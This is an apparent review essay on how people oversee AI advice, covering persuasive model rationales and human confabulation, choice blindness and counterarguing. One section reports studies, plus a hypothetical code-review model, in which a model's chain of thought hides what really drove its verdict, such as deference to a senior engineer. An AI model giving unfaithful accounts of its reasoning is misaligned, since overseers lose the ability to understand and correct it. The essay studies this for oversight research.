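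A medical student might reasonably defer to a model that knows more medicine, but people have less reason to defer on common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested common sense with 100 everyday questions. One asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one rationale for the answer "bedroom", describing a bedroom as a private space, and one against it, pointing out that people in many households share theirs. The rationales add no evidence about this person, but they bring to mind circumstances in which the answer would be good or bad, much as a high or low anchor can influence which facts people recall.

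The researchers took the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, showed each with a rationale, and had five people rate how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). On the two sets of questions, wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 2.86 with a rationale in favour and 1.85 and 1.96 with a rationale against, a difference of almost a full point. A favourable rationale raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points compared with earlier ratings from other people who saw no rationale.

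Favourable rationales had the opposite effect on correct answers, lowering their ratings by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a model argues that something obvious is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. The earlier ratings came from a separate study, so differences between the two groups of raters could also have contributed. If the effect is real, showing readers a model's reasoning can create disagreement as well as agreement. A reviewer who was about to approve a code change may start to doubt it because the model defends something that was obviously fine. If she then rejected the change, that doubt would be her real reason, even though nothing in the code had prompted it.

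### When explanations make people harder to persuade

Some studies have found that explanations make people less likely to follow a model, and the kind of explanation seems to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes Stanford research on the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation. Explanations can reduce overreliance when checking them is easier than doing the task. If the explanation is that line 212 stops the loop after five attempts, the code reviewer can look at line 212. If it is that the change follows good practice and carries little risk, she can only check it by reviewing the whole change, and she may decide to accept it instead. The difference between objective and subjective criteria in the MIT Solve experiment fits this account.

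Explanations can also reveal something objectionable that the answer alone would hide. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. Following the recommendation would have maximised profit, so this was not strictly a reduction in overreliance. Participants objected to how the AI had reached its recommendation, which they knew only from the explanation.

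When participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less often when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests they preferred not to learn about discrimination they would profit from. An overseer with a deadline or a quota may be similarly motivated to skip the model's reasoning.

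In a second experiment, Chan found that explanations improved decisions when people had private information, although participants undervalued the explanations. This seems to contradict the hiring experiment, where reasoning made people use their private information less. One possible difference is that people can learn from an explanation which facts the model has already counted, and then add the rest. Chen's participants already knew which fact the model lacked, so the reasoning could give them only an argument for the model's answer.

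### When the text is not what produced the answer

Even if an overseer reads the reasoning critically and isn't swayed by it, the text may leave out what led to the answer. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps usually improve accuracy because the model uses them to produce the answer, but other things in the prompt or the model's training can affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

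Researchers can test for this by changing something that shouldn't matter. Suppose they give a reviewing model two copies of the payment code and add a remark to the second that a senior engineer likes the change. The model rejects the first copy and approves the second. If repeated trials give the same result, the remark is influencing the verdict. If the reasoning for the second copy mentions only the passing tests and the timeout, it is unfaithful. The same test defines what counts as a human overseer's real grounds, but it is easier to run on a model, which can judge the same code repeatedly without remembering its last verdict.

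*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models can rationalise biases introduced through their prompts without mentioning them, and Lanham and colleagues found that more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. Those models are old now, and the second result especially may not hold for current ones. But readers still can't assume that a chain of thought is complete because it reads well.

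Many overseers don't see the chain of thought. Lack and colleagues point out that products often hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "evaluating". Henselmans and colleagues got encrypted reasoning from GPT-5.4 and only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A summary can misrepresent the reasoning it condenses, which may already misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

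Their own experiment compared what models wrote before a verdict with how they justified it afterwards. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. For the eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, they could read, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort both texts by type of argument. The types include appeals to a value the action serves, to its consequences, and to a rule that requires it.

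Depending on the model, the justification used the same type of argument as the earlier reasoning in 58% to 80% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from roughly 8% in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models shift towards arguments that are easier to defend in a short text.

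Some of the mismatches may come from the sorting, since one model did all of it and a text can contain several types of argument. The comparison cannot show which text is faithful, if either is, because it examines only what the models wrote, not what caused their verdicts. It does show that an overseer who argues with a model's justification may be addressing something quite different from the reasoning that came before it.

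The researchers then asked each model critical questions about its arguments, and the models generally answered well. When a question exposed a weakness, they tended to qualify the challenged claim without giving it up, and they contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. An overseer who presses a model on its reasons can therefore expect a more careful version of the same argument, but even a good defence does not show that the argument produced the verdict.

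Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, which goes too far when the reasons are easy to check. If a model points out a missing limit on line 212, it has helped the reviewer find a flaw, whatever led it to mention that line. Unfaithful reasoning is a bigger problem when the reviewer wants to use it to learn why the model answers as it does, or to correct the model by refuting that reasoning.

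Suppose the model approved the payment code because of the senior engineer's remark, but its displayed reasoning cites the fact that all the tests pass. The reviewer discovers that no test covers a bank server that stays down and writes this in her rejection. She has refuted a sentence that played no part in the approval, so the model can give another reason and approve the next faulty change that a senior engineer likes. Her comment may be sound, and it may also be faithful if the missing test is why she rejected the change. But a developer who acts on it will write a better test and leave the model's deference to senior engineers unchanged.

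## Whether people know why they disagree

If someone asked the reviewer why she rejected the payment code, she would probably say that no test covered a bank server that stays down. She would answer easily, as though she had observed the reason directly. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over whether people can observe the causes of their own judgments or only guess at them. If they only guess, an overseer who writes her reasons in a comment box may be giving her theory of what should have influenced her.

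### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known argument that people guess at their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

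Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions readily because they consult a general theory of what causes that kind of response, then name whatever seems plausible. Someone who preferred the pair of stockings on the right would credit its good fabric, for example, because its position doesn't seem a plausible reason to prefer it. If this is correct, an outsider with the same theory should give the same answer.

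They found such a match when 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own reactions were no better than these guesses.

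They also describe an unpublished study of anchoring by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, in which 60 students estimated how people had behaved on average in three psychology experiments. Some first learned how one participant had behaved. This example strongly influenced their estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. An overseer who says that a model's estimate influenced her "a little" may likewise not know how much it did.

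People can also confuse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Students watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these qualities had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made the qualities irritating. A reviewer who already distrusts a tool could likewise find its comments badly written, then cite the bad writing as her reason for distrust.

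These results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also expected people to report accurately when an influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the response.

The stockings study is also an unusual test. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that people may have access to a reason they fail to report. It may also be sensible to give and defend an implausible answer when a psychologist asks which of several identical things is best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal in this case.

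A shopper's answer may even have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers looked along the row before choosing. The last pair may have seemed finer when a shopper reached it. "It seemed finer" would then be a faithful reason, since she would have chosen another pair if it hadn't, but she wouldn't know that its position had made it seem finer. Similarly, the code reviewer may know that a change struck her as careless without knowing that the tool's name gave her that impression.

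### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment shows a pattern across a group, but it can't identify any one shopper who gave a false reason, because some would have picked the right-hand pair in any position. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that no experimental programme had followed up Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. Johansson's team had already devised a method that tests individuals.

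In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter showed each participant two photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the face the participant had rejected. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice such a swap, and people often give reasons for the choice they didn't make.

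The researchers tested 120 people and left out two who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including every swap they picked out afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the faces, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap.

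Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as emotional, specific and confident as explanations for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few explanations fitted only the face originally chosen, such as one mentioning a smile when the face in the participant's hand was solemn.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent explanations for choices nobody has tampered with. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because true and invented explanations can sound alike. It does show that confidence and detail are poor evidence that a written objection gives the writer's real reasons.

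People also had little reason to check which photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that gave participants cues about the experimenter's competence. Participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Trust in the experimenter to hand over the right photograph may therefore explain some of the blindness. An overseer who trusts her software to record her verdicts correctly is in much the same position.

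Another possibility is that people's preferences change without their realising it. Someone who sees the swapped face might believe she chose it, come to prefer it, and then correctly report what she likes about it. Her only mistake would be thinking that she preferred it all along. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides some support for this. In the study, 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. They repeated their first choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap, and 43.8% of the time after a swap they had not noticed.

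Those figures suggest that many people did come to prefer the other face, but they don't show when the preference changed. A participant might have changed her mind when she saw the card, or only after she had invented reasons for preferring that face. Either way, those reasons did not cause her original choice, though they may be real reasons for what she prefers now. Similarly, the code reviewer's objection may explain the "no" she submits without explaining her initial "no".

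People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, had 80 people choose between faces with a mouse. When the cursor went where they aimed it but the faces had secretly changed places, they accepted the wrong face in 77% of trials. In another condition, the computer forced the cursor to the wrong side but then showed the face they wanted there. They rejected that face in 59% of trials and were very confident that they preferred the other one. They apparently relied more on the feeling of having moved to the wrong place than on the face they saw.

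### Verdicts first, arguments afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments usually don't rest on reasons, even though they are supposed to. On his account, a quick intuition, such as a flash of disgust, produces the judgment, and the person then looks for arguments to support it, as a lawyer does for a client.

One of his examples is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Many people say this was wrong because a child might have inherited a disorder or the siblings would suffer emotionally. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these things out, they often still say it was wrong and admit they can't explain why. If people remain just as sure of a judgment after giving up their reason for it, the judgment probably didn't depend on that reason. But they may doubt that the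 act would be harmless, in which case harm could have been their reason from the start.

Haidt thought that arguments mostly work between people, when one person's argument gives another a new intuition. Cushman places him near Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others. If they are right, an overseer's written objection is better suited to convincing the code's author than to showing a manager what led the overseer to reject the code.

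### A hundred choices between homes

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). In five studies with a total of 1,144 people, Morris, Carlson and colleagues compared what people said had mattered to them with what their choices showed had mattered.

In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third study, participants chose between real films described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would ask about it afterwards.

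When the choices were over, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding everything on one attribute. The researchers then estimated the same things from the choices alone. The basic model gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results:

value = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 9 × score 9)

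Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen has a value of 0.695. One that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen has a value of 0.575, so she should choose the first. A computer can work backwards from her 100 choices to find the weights that best predict them. The researchers did this for the basic model and for versions with shortcuts, since only 40% of participants used the full calculation.

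For each participant, they then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that fitted her choices. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In two further studies, observers saw all of another participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts. The observers, unlike the original participants, earned a bonus for accuracy.

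| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who identified all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are high. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision researchers and others in the field to predict the result for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher value.

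About half the participants in the two home studies based their decisions on a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who looks only at size gets a perfect correlation just by remembering that she did. But as the table shows, leaving these participants out lowers the averages only slightly. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, but still did much better than the one in six expected from guessing.

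Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. Reasoning ability, attention, experience with similar choices and answers to questionnaires about self-insight did not reliably predict who would be accurate. An organisation therefore can't identify the overseers who know their own reasons by asking them how well they know themselves.

### How far the two sides disagree

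Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and plausible. An attribute in a labelled table is both, so the accuracy of the reports about the home choices fits their theory. The results conflict with their view that even accurate reports come from general theories of behaviour, which outsiders share. The observers had such theories, all 100 choices and a financial incentive, but they knew less about what had influenced the choices than the people who had made them.

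Morris and colleagues think this advantage probably comes from introspection, but they can't rule out other private knowledge. For example, a participant might remember how much she hated a small flat and infer that size mattered. They doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging. Either way, a manager who wants to know what an overseer generally cares about may learn more by asking her than by studying her record.

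The home study could hardly have detected an error like the shoppers'. The researchers shuffled the positions of the homes, included only the nine attributes in their models, and didn't ask participants about position. If a participant had favoured whichever home was on the right, this preference would have appeared as noise in the models. She could have reported her weights almost perfectly without knowing she had it. Morris and colleagues propose testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues on their choices.

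They also measured what mattered to people across 100 choices, whereas an objection usually explains one verdict. A person can know that she cares most about size and still be wrong about why she turned down a particular home. The code reviewer may know that she tends to reject changes with missing tests, but her comment would be unfaithful if she used this tendency to explain a rejection that came from her distrust of the tool.

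### What an invented reason can still contain

Cushman defends rationalization but accepts much of what Nisbett, Wilson and Haidt say, including that instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do without passing through beliefs or desires. He argues that evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so they tend to lead people to act sensibly. A person who asks what belief would have made her action reasonable may therefore arrive at a true belief that she never held before.

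His example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants. A mother may avoid them only because other mothers do. If she then tells herself that she avoided them because they are dangerous, she is wrong about her reason, but her belief that they are dangerous is correct. She can also apply that belief to cases the taboo doesn't cover, such as feeding a sick relative.

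This works only if the invented reason fits what the person already knows. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain it by supposing that snakes bite or that they fire crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but what the person knows about animals rules out the second. Cushman compares this to a form of statistical inference that combines how well a belief would explain the action with how likely the belief was beforehand.

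He also notes that people can forget the details of an experience but keep the feeling it left. The code reviewer may have dealt with an endless retry loop years ago and now remember only that code like this makes her uneasy. When she looks for a reason and finds the missing limit, she may be reconstructing what first made her uneasy.

Several commentators question whether this happens often enough to make rationalization useful. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist who dismisses her colleagues' criticism by telling herself that they can't understand her original ideas. If she believes this, she will plan her career on a false picture of her abilities. He says that whether the benefits outweigh such cases is an empirical question. Thomas, Sarnecka and a third author argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs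 less accurate.

Altay and Mercier (2020) think rationalizations serve to protect a person's reputation, and that they affect later behaviour because other people hold her to them. They see no evidence that rationalizing improves reasoning or decisions. On their view, an overseer will tend to give reasons her colleagues respect, such as "the loop has no limit" rather than "this tool annoys me", whichever is her real reason.

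Stafford argues that there is less rationalization to explain than Cushman assumes. In one of Cushman's main examples, people who believed they had chosen a holiday destination changed their ratings of it by about 1% of the scale. In the classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the largest shift was about 13%. But these numbers measure how far people adjust their preferences to fit their actions, which is little guide to how often they misstate their reasons.

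Cushman's argument also depends on where an intuition comes from. A programmer who has spent years seeing which changes break the shop has had her instincts corrected many times, unlike a rater who scores medical answers and never learns which were right. Asking the programmer to explain her unease is therefore more likely to reveal a real flaw, although that flaw may not be why she said no.

### Which reasons an overseer can report

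An overseer is most likely to know her reasons when her task resembles choosing between the homes. A reviewer who checks every change for passing tests, limits on loops and access to card numbers is judging a few visible things that she can consider separately, and she can probably say which generally matter most to her. She is much less likely to know that she favoured an answer because it came second, trusted it because it sounded confident, or rejected it because of how the first few lines struck her. Morris and colleagues warn that attributes may be harder to report when nobody sets them out in a table, and that people may be unaware of their social biases or unwilling to admit them.

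Nobody in these experiments argued with an advisor, and in the stockings study no salesman recommended a pair and explained why. A model's displayed reasoning adds a list of noticeable, plausible considerations, and people tend to name such considerations as the causes of their judgments.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, suggests that people can be wrong about what influenced their thinking. Participants had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint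 that Maier had found useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

Displayed reasoning could act as the same kind of false hint. Suppose the reviewer turns against the payment code because of the tool's name, then reads the model's claim that all the tests pass. The claim makes her think of test coverage, she finds a gap, and she sincerely reports the gap as her reason. If the gap really was what bothered her, the model's claim could help her put that into words.

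## How composing a counterargument changes the person who composes it

The reviewer has to search the code and her memory for evidence against the model's answer in order to write an objection. The search may change her opinion or make her surer of it. Psychologists have studied both effects by having people argue about prices, logic problems and political issues. The participants were not judging an AI system's advice, so applying the results to overseers is an inference.

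### Arguing against a number

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several errors of judgment all occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested a remedy in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about the death penalty and one on how they check a first impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

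One plausible reason is that people told to be fair think they already are, while a specific question gives them something to do. In the death penalty experiment, participants were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had supported the other side. The code reviewer could ask herself whether she would have objected to the loop if a colleague she likes had written it.

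Mussweiler and Strack applied the idea to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked each whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half the experts then gave their own estimate. Before the other half gave theirs, he told them that a friend considered the high figure too high, or the low figure too low, and asked for reasons against the figure they had heard.

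| Average estimate, in marks | After hearing 2,800 | After hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the figure reduced the gap by two-thirds. The two anchors were 2,200 marks apart, so the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16 (calculated here from averages instead of medians).

Mussweiler and Strack think that arguing against an anchor reduces its influence by correcting the one-sided recall it causes. A mechanic who has just considered whether a car is worth 5,000 marks has its good points in mind, and asking him what argues against that figure makes him think of the rust and the mileage too. If they are right, experts who found more arguments against the figure should have been less influenced by it. Among those who heard the high figure, experts who gave more arguments tended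 to give lower estimates, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and fell short of statistical significance. There was no reliable correlation for the low figure, which most experts found reasonable and could say little against.

The friend's opinion was itself advice, so the experts may have moved towards it without needing any arguments of their own. In a second study, which avoids this problem, 31 students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as random. Some students then listed three arguments that the events would happen, some listed three that they wouldn't, and some listed none.

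The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, by a similar amount for both anchors. Students who argued against 80% ended up 0.26 standard deviations below the average estimate, while students who argued against 20% ended up 0.12 above it. This reversed the usual pattern, in which a higher anchor produces higher estimates. With about ten students in each group, the reversal may be chance, but it shows how arguing against a number could overcorrect for its influence, since nothing guarantees that the argument will shift the estimate by the right amount.

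A much larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues recruited 1,221 British public managers and employees online. Participants saw a low or a high figure, then set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance. Before answering, some had to give two reasons why the figure was inappropriate. Giving reasons narrowed the gap between the low and high groups from 20.0 to 13.8 days for the deadline, and from 18.6 to 9.8 points for the rating. Across the two tasks, the four shifts in the low and high groups' answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations.

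The researchers asked for only two reasons because earlier work on hindsight bias had found that listing two helped but listing ten did not. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason may conclude that the figure was right. A form that requires five objections to every model output could therefore lead some overseers to accept the output.

The instructions also told participants whether the figure was too high or too low, which an overseer usually has to work out for herself. If the model's estimate is accurate, arguing against it may lead her away from the truth. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that arguing against a figure can spoil a good judgment when there was no distortion to correct. Their experiment may contain an example. An independent expert had valued the Opel at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Experts who heard 5,000 and gave no arguments averaged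 3,563, between the two prices, while those who argued against it averaged 3,130, below both.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

The car experts argued against someone else's figure before committing to their own. An overseer who has already rejected an answer also has a verdict to defend, and people check their arguments for their own side less carefully.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. In one kind of problem, a shop sells apples and other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruit is not organic.

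Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another person's answer and argument, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers used the choice-blindness trick by presenting the participant's own argument as someone else's and telling her she had given a different answer.

When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the others, 56% had rejected their own argument. The rate was 66% when the argument supported a wrong answer and 41% when it supported the right one. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 58% had rejected their own argument, with rates of 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

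The second experiment also tested the effect of writing an argument. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later doctored, 141 people kept their answer and 23 changed it. They were about as likely to give up a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%), so arguing for an answer did not help them judge whether it was right. Most of their arguments were not the real grounds for their answers, because the answers came first and would have been the same without the arguments.

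The overall rejection rates are less informative than the difference in rejection rates between right and wrong answers. The analysis had to leave out people who noticed the trick, since they knew whose argument they were reading. But people who had answered correctly noticed it more often, so the remaining group contained a larger share of people with bad arguments to reject. Some may also have rejected the argument out of loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs, as people did in the same team's later study of life expectancy estimates.

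The experiment attributed the right answer to participants who had answered wrongly. Some may have kept that answer because it looked right, without finding a flaw in the argument against it. The experiment shows that people reach better answers when their own argument is presented as an opponent's, but not that they find its flaws.

Still, the result suggests that the code reviewer is likely to read the model's case for approval critically when she disagrees with it, but probably gives her own case much less scrutiny when she writes her comment. Checking the settings file would have refuted her argument that a missing limit means the loop will run forever, and she might have checked if the model had made that argument.

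### Reasoning as a tool for persuading others

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), offer an explanation for this difference. People depend heavily on information from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners judge how far to trust a speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still persuade them by showing that the claim follows from what they accept. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments. If so, we would expect a speaker to look for arguments for her own side and a listener to try not to be misled.

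The theory also explains why people settle for weak arguments. Trouche and colleagues point out that finding the best argument for a particular listener takes effort, and that it is often more efficient to start with a simple one, hear what is wrong with it, and improve it. A reviewer writing in a comment box gets no reply, so their opening argument may go on record without the improvements a conversation would have prompted.

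Mercier and Sperber distinguish an inference, a mental process that produces a belief, from an argument, which sets out premises and a conclusion. On their view, people can be aware of what they have inferred but never of the process that produced it. Most people believe they exist without having looked for a reason. If someone asked them for one, they would probably find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing. The argument would be a sound reason for their belief but not an accurate account of how they came to hold it.

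They don't conclude that every stated reason is like this. Sometimes a person does accept a claim because she has considered an argument for it. If a reviewer was ready to approve but changed her mind after following a colleague's argument about the missing limit, she can truthfully give that argument as her reason.

The claim about evolution is difficult to test, and the experimental results have a simpler explanation. Trouche and colleagues note that people also check other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. Anyone defending her own verdict agrees with it, so agreement alone may account for most of the laziness. If so, a colleague who dislikes the tool as much as the reviewer does may be no better than she is at spotting a weak objection to its work.

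### Scrutiny that falls on one side

Even careful scrutiny can be selective. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had people evaluate arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also argued against opposing arguments but accepted favourable ones uncritically, a pattern Taber and Lodge call disconfirmation bias. Opinions became more extreme as a result, especially among participants who knew the most about politics.

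An overseer with this bias would examine the model's reasoning closely when she disliked its answer and accept the same reasoning without scrutiny when she liked it. The flaws she reported could all be real, but she would never look for others, such as an endless loop in a code change she was eager to approve.

The experiments don't prove that the participants were unreasonable. Many people have heard arguments about gun control for years, and they may rate an opposing argument as weak because they already know a good answer to it. A reviewer who distrusts a tool with a bad record can likewise be reasonable.

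Later studies have cast doubt on the claim that opposing arguments make opinions more extreme. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no such backlash in three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. *Confronting Core Issues* tested whether backlash occurs only on issues people care about deeply. Participants named the issues most important to them, and the researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write personalised arguments for and against their positions. None of the paper's three studies found evidence of polarisation. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist who trained in Taber and Lodge's approach, describes research on Covid-19 misinformation in which beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptical people.

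These findings don't rule out the disconfirmation bias, because a person can argue with every paragraph of a text and still move a little towards its conclusion. Similarly, Yaniv's better-informed students gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimates, but moved further towards it in absolute terms. An overseer who reads the model's reasoning with hostility may therefore give a one-sided account of its faults without becoming any more opposed to its answer.

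### Surer after winning, and surer after losing

Arguing can also change people's certainty about an opinion without changing the opinion. In experiments that Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty published in 2002, students argued against a proposal for compulsory exams at their university. The students read the same text, but the researchers told some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Students who resisted what they believed was a strong case became surer of their original opinion, while those who resisted a supposedly weak case did not.

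Tormala and Petty later found the same rise in certainty when the message came from an expert, but not when it came from someone without expertise. The rise also depended on people thinking hard about the message. They suggest this pattern arises because people notice their own resistance, and an opinion that has survived a serious attack seems well founded.

That conclusion can be reasonable, but only if the person has good replies. In the 2002 experiments, the students' certainty depended on a label the researchers had attached to the text. In 2006, Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson found that people became less certain when they thought their own counterarguments were weak. Trouche and colleagues' findings suggest that people often don't notice such weakness on their own.

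Overseers often work under the conditions that raised certainty in these experiments. They may regard the model as an expert, its reasoning may look thorough, and refuting it takes effort. Research on advice-taking found that a model's good reputation makes people more likely to follow its advice, but it may also make those who reject the advice surer that they are right. A reviewer could be more confident in the same mistaken objection about the loop after raising it against a respected model than against a poor one. This prediction comes from research on persuasion by people and needs testing with AI advice.

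People can also become more certain when they try to refute an argument and fail. In 2004, Derek Rucker and Petty gave participants an advertisement that made hard-to-fault arguments for a pain reliever. They asked some people to find fault with it and others simply to think about it. The two groups ended up with similarly favourable opinions of the product, but people who had tried and failed to find faults were more certain of their opinions, apparently because they believed they had considered both sides.

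A failed search for flaws is evidence that there are none, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose that 20% of code changes contain a serious bug, and that the reviewer never reports a bug that isn't there. If she finds nothing, the chance that the change still has a bug is:

chance of a bug = (0.20 × share of bugs she misses) / (0.20 × share of bugs she misses + 0.80)

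If a reviewer who usually misses 20% of bugs searches the code and finds none, the chance that it contains one falls from 20% to about 5%, and she has good reason to feel reassured. If she usually misses 90%, the chance falls only to about 18%. She may feel equally reassured in both cases, because she made an honest effort and found nothing. An overseer judging work beyond her expertise is probably closer to the second case. Rucker and Petty's result suggests that asking such an overseer to attack the model's answer could increase overreliance, although they did not test this.

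### Coming to hold the view one has argued for

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues studied people who, unlike the arguers discussed so far, defended a position they mistakenly believed was their own. The paper cites a 1954 study by Irving Janis and Bert King in which people who argued for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved towards it more than a passive group did. But those participants knew that someone else had assigned them the position.

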